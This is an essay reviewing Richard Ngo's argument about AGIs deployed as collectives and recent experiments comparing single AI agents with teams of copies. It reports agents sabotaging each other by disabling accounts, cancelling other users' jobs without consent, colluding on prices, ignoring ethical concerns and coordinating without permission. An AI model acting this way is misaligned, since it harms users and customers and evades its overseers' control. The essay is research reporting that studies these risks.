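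Groups can also go wrong in ways that don't show up in any one member. Researchers at Anthropic have warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results on a large scale. For example, if each copy trusted messages from other copies slightly too much, that would do no harm in a copy working alone, but it could let one mistake spread through a large group. A developer who tested only the original would miss this flaw.

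Despite this, Ngo doubted that deployment as a collective should change alignment research much, although he believed the claim and acknowledged that further thought might reveal ways it should. He also reworded his post after the commenter objected that safety researchers had never limited themselves to a single AGI. His doubt is easier to accept for research on a single AI's goals, which a developer would need to get right whether it deploys one copy or many, than for testing, since his own example implies that somebody has to test the copies together.

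### Training matters more than form

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo concludes that the way a collective's members are trained will mainly determine how much more dangerous it is than an equally intelligent single AGI. If both are trained the same way, he finds it much less clear which to prefer.

The wider sequence explains why Ngo put so much weight on training. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of safety research, agents that interact in a complex environment can develop sophisticated behaviour only indirectly related to what they are rewarded for. Evolution, for example, produced humans who can learn chess. It may also have produced deception, manipulation and the desire for power, and Ngo thought it plausible that competition between humans drove much of this. AGIs trained to compete with each other might acquire similar motives, and later training on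 useful tasks might not remove them. He expected an AGI trained only to answer questions to be safer.

Commenters on his 2021 list pointed out that honesty evolved among humans too, but disagreed about whether the same would happen among AIs. One argued that human honesty had depended on benefits to the group, and that AIs trained with each other might face a similar pressure while an AI trained alone among humans would not. Another asked whether AIs that became honest in this way would be honest only with each other. That would be bad for safety, because the AIs could cooperate more easily but people could not trust them any more than before.

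This makes the route to a collective important. A developer who copies an AGI trained without competition gets a collective whose members never had to outwit rivals. Developers who train many agents together have less control over what the agents learn from one another, though Ngo suggests that developers could encourage or discourage in-depth communication between the agents. He also asks for more arguments on both sides, since these might affect how developers choose to train AGIs. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, part of a survey of safety research, lists Ngo among the people in this area and estimates that about ten people work on such questions full time.

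In his next post, in September 2020, Ngo argued that collectives might also be safer because developers can deploy them in more constrained ways.

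## What tests and deployments of AI agent teams show

Today's teams of AI agents look like small versions of Ngo's collective. A typical team consists of copies of one general-purpose language model. Each copy has its own instructions and memory, and finds out what the others are doing only through messages and shared files. Most experiments so far have used between two and 80 copies, compared with the thousands Ngo wrote about.

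Some developers now train such agents together, which makes Ngo's distinction between a collective and a single system less clear. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes methods that give several language-model agents one shared reward. Other methods address credit assignment by rewarding each agent for its contribution to a discussion, such as a message that corrects later answers. These teams combine generally capable members with joint training, a combination Ngo thought unlikely.

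### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Ten agents usually get more done than one, if only because they use about ten times as much computing power. To find out whether teamwork itself helps, an experimenter has to give a single agent as much computing power as the whole team. Ngo's views suggest the result could go either way. He expects copies to solve hard problems by dividing them up, but he also expects a single mind to get more out of a given amount of brainpower.

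Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers end to end. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, talked to each other directly, or did both.

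| Tasks | Single agent's score (0 to 1) | Best kind of team, relative to single agent | Worst kind of team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39% | −70% |

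Teams gained most when the work could be split into separate pieces. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In the video game Minecraft, by contrast, each step in making an item depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. By Amdahl's law, extra workers can't speed up sequential work, and here they made the results worse because they used part of a fixed budget on messages.

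Using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all six sets of tasks. Teams tended to do worse once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Better models may therefore benefit less from teammates on any given job, though people will presumably give them harder jobs. The results come from teams of at most four agents running models from 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance, so some of the gain in financial analysis may come from the extra computation.

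Many comparisons of agent teams with single models don't let the single model try several times, though this is a simple way to spend extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates the problem with data from a 2025 study of debate by Choi and colleagues. One answer from one model was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a majority vote over five answers, without any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, which was 4.5 points better than one answer but about three points worse than the vote. Across the nine studies in the audit, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below a single model that had either several attempts or a matched budget.

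These tests don't settle Ngo's claim about doubling a brain, because the single agent was always the same model with more steps or attempts, not a larger network trained with the extra resources. A larger network might do even better, so the tests may understate how much efficiency a collective loses.

### Copies that share what they learn

Messages can carry new evidence only if the agents know different things. If they have all read the same exam question, a message can save one of them some thinking but can't add information that wasn't in the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version of this, and points out that useful evidence may lie only in the combination of what the agents know. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. They can work out the answer only by pooling all three results, because any two give no information about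 it. The cultural learning Ngo describes depends on the copies knowing different things, which they would because each would be working on something different.

The agents still have to share what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while individual members held the facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running the model Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36% of the time. This fits Ngo's expectation that coordination will improve along with other skills. But coordination can also lag far behind individual ability, since the models in the weaker groups could solve the problem alone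 when given all the facts.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested cultural learning more directly. They gave identical agents a shared log for their findings, with no coordinator or assigned roles. The agents played 25 unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules they had to work out. Teams of five solved a game in 8.0% of trials on average. When five agents worked separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeded was 2.2%. By this measure, it would take 33 separate agents to match a team of five.

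The game FT09 shows how the expected results for separate agents were calculated. Six of 64 single agents solved it. If you pick three of those 64 runs at random, the chance that at least one succeeded is 1 − (58 × 57 × 56)/(64 × 63 × 62), or about 26%. Teams of three that shared their findings solved the game 90% of the time. None of the 64 single agents solved another game, LP85, but teams of five solved it in 65% of trials. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, so the overall result depends heavily on a few games like these.

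The teams of five used about twice as many tokens as five separate agents. The extra tokens alone probably don't explain their success, because a single agent with five times the usual allowance of moves did far worse than a team on LP85. But when five agents had to share one agent's allowance, they did worse than a single agent using it alone. Each copy apparently needs enough resources to discover something worth sharing.

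A longer research task shows more clearly how the sharing worked. Four agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. One of them saved space by using the same part of its network nine times, and the other three adopted this design within ten minutes. They then improved different parts of it, and the final version, which merged two lines of work, took up 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately produced a program of 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes. This is the cumulative progress that Ngo describes, although the result comes from few runs.

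The agents could also score their attempts and so identify which ideas were worth copying. On a set of computer tasks without reliable feedback along the way, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. A collective making strategic decisions would often be unable to score its attempts, so its members might copy one another's mistakes.

Copying can also stop a group from exploring. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had groups of ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. Each agent earned its own reward and could look at what another had chosen. A simple hand-written rule earned more when it could see other agents' choices, so the information was useful. But agents using three small open language models did not clearly outperform agents that learned separately with the same number of tokens. In the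 clearest case, the agents settled on options their peers had already found and stopped trying others. Park and colleagues had told their agents to start with different approaches and to keep some variation after copying, which may partly explain why the results differed.

Anthropic tested sharing in a larger group. It gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The group found 266 flaws, or about ten per million tokens, while agents working separately found 21, or about three per million. But the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. The experiment does offer some evidence on whether identical copies can specialise, a question Genewein and colleagues left open. The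 agents in the group built their own tools and came to concentrate on particular types of flaw.

### Whether a safe model makes a safe team

An experiment that compares one agent with a team of its copies holds training fixed, which is the case Ngo found hard to judge. It doesn't quite match his comparison, because the agent and the team may differ in ability, but it shows how a model's behaviour changes when it works in a group.

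Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. That would cost an average of $1,445 a patient even if it treated nobody else. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

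Programs written by a single agent running Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, caught 59 percentage points more of the cases than programs written by a team of one manager and eight programmers running the same model. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had a gap of only 3 points, while four other Claude models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't safely predict how a team will behave from tests of one copy, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

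Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they often failed to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. A statistical adjustment like this can't prove cause and effect, and the same behaviour explained much less of the gap in news recommendations.

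Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. A group chat, which made the team more like Ngo's communicating copies, helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the more capable models. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Teams then behaved about as safely as a single agent, though one model was a partial exception on the news task. This supports Ngo's view that a collective is easy to reorganise, since the change needed new instructions but no retraining. But the researchers made the change, which the teams hadn't found for themselves.

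The two tasks came from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which had already reported a safety gap on both, so they weren't a random sample of what teams do. Shen and colleagues also had agents write proposals for ten business clients, in scenarios based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored 0.55 higher than a single agent's on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them.

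The newer Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap on the proposals and the sepsis task, but not on news recommendations. OpenAI's models showed little or no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. There is no clear trend toward smaller gaps in newer models, since the largest sepsis gaps that Srinivasan and colleagues found were in models newer than Opus 4.5.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, so they may fail together. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. In another, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all chose to ask again and again, which would have been a nuisance from one agent but made the system almost useless when the whole group did it. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

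### Copies that work for different people

Some experiments gave the copies different users, whose wishes could conflict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent that served several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in which the users had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order. Teams did worse overall in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other.

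In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator running Claude Opus 5 reached 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents reached 30%. Larger teams were also less active. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

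Conflicting goals made these groups less effective, as Ngo expected, but the groups could still do harm. Agents running OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen model cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run on average. Opus 5 agents never did this, so the behavior depended on the model as well as the conflict.

Copies behaved worse when their instructions were incompatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model in the test sabotaged one another, for example by disabling each other's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or didn't settle. Dai's argument that copies would be easy to coordinate assumed that they all served the same person, and these results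 show that coordination can be much harder when that assumption doesn't hold.

Agents with competing aims can also cooperate at other people's expense. In a simulated market, Anthropic told three to eight agents to maximise their own profits. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Each agent could profit from a bigger share of the market, but they could all profit from higher prices, so customers gained little from their rivalry.

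### What deployments can add

Real projects can involve far more agents than these experiments. Jha and colleagues report that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids always have smooth solutions. This shows that a very large group of agents can complete hard research, but not that the agents needed each other. To test that, OpenAI would have to give the same amount of computation to one agent, and also to 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate.

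A smaller project comes close to Ngo's picture of AIs that do AI research. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and shared their findings on a forum. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the copies outperformed human researchers. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains then vanished in production. The comparison with humans also doesn't show how much the forum helped, because nine copies working separately might have outperformed them too.

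Case reports of harm have the same weakness. In a 2026 security incident, OpenAI agents coordinated without permission, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes a lack of evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the coordination. Such an incident proves that unauthorised coordination can happen, but without a comparison it can't show how often this happens or whether a single agent would have done as much damage.

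Hammond and colleagues warn that a group can have capabilities or goals that none of its members has. Results on the game LP85 come close to showing such a capability. A single agent failed 64 times in a row, so its true chance of success could plausibly be as high as 4.6%. At that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed about 21% of the time, far below the 65% that communicating teams achieved. The experiments produced no comparable example of a group goal that the members lacked. But a team can do harm without a new goal, and on the sepsis task this often happened simply because no agent took responsibility for the finished program.
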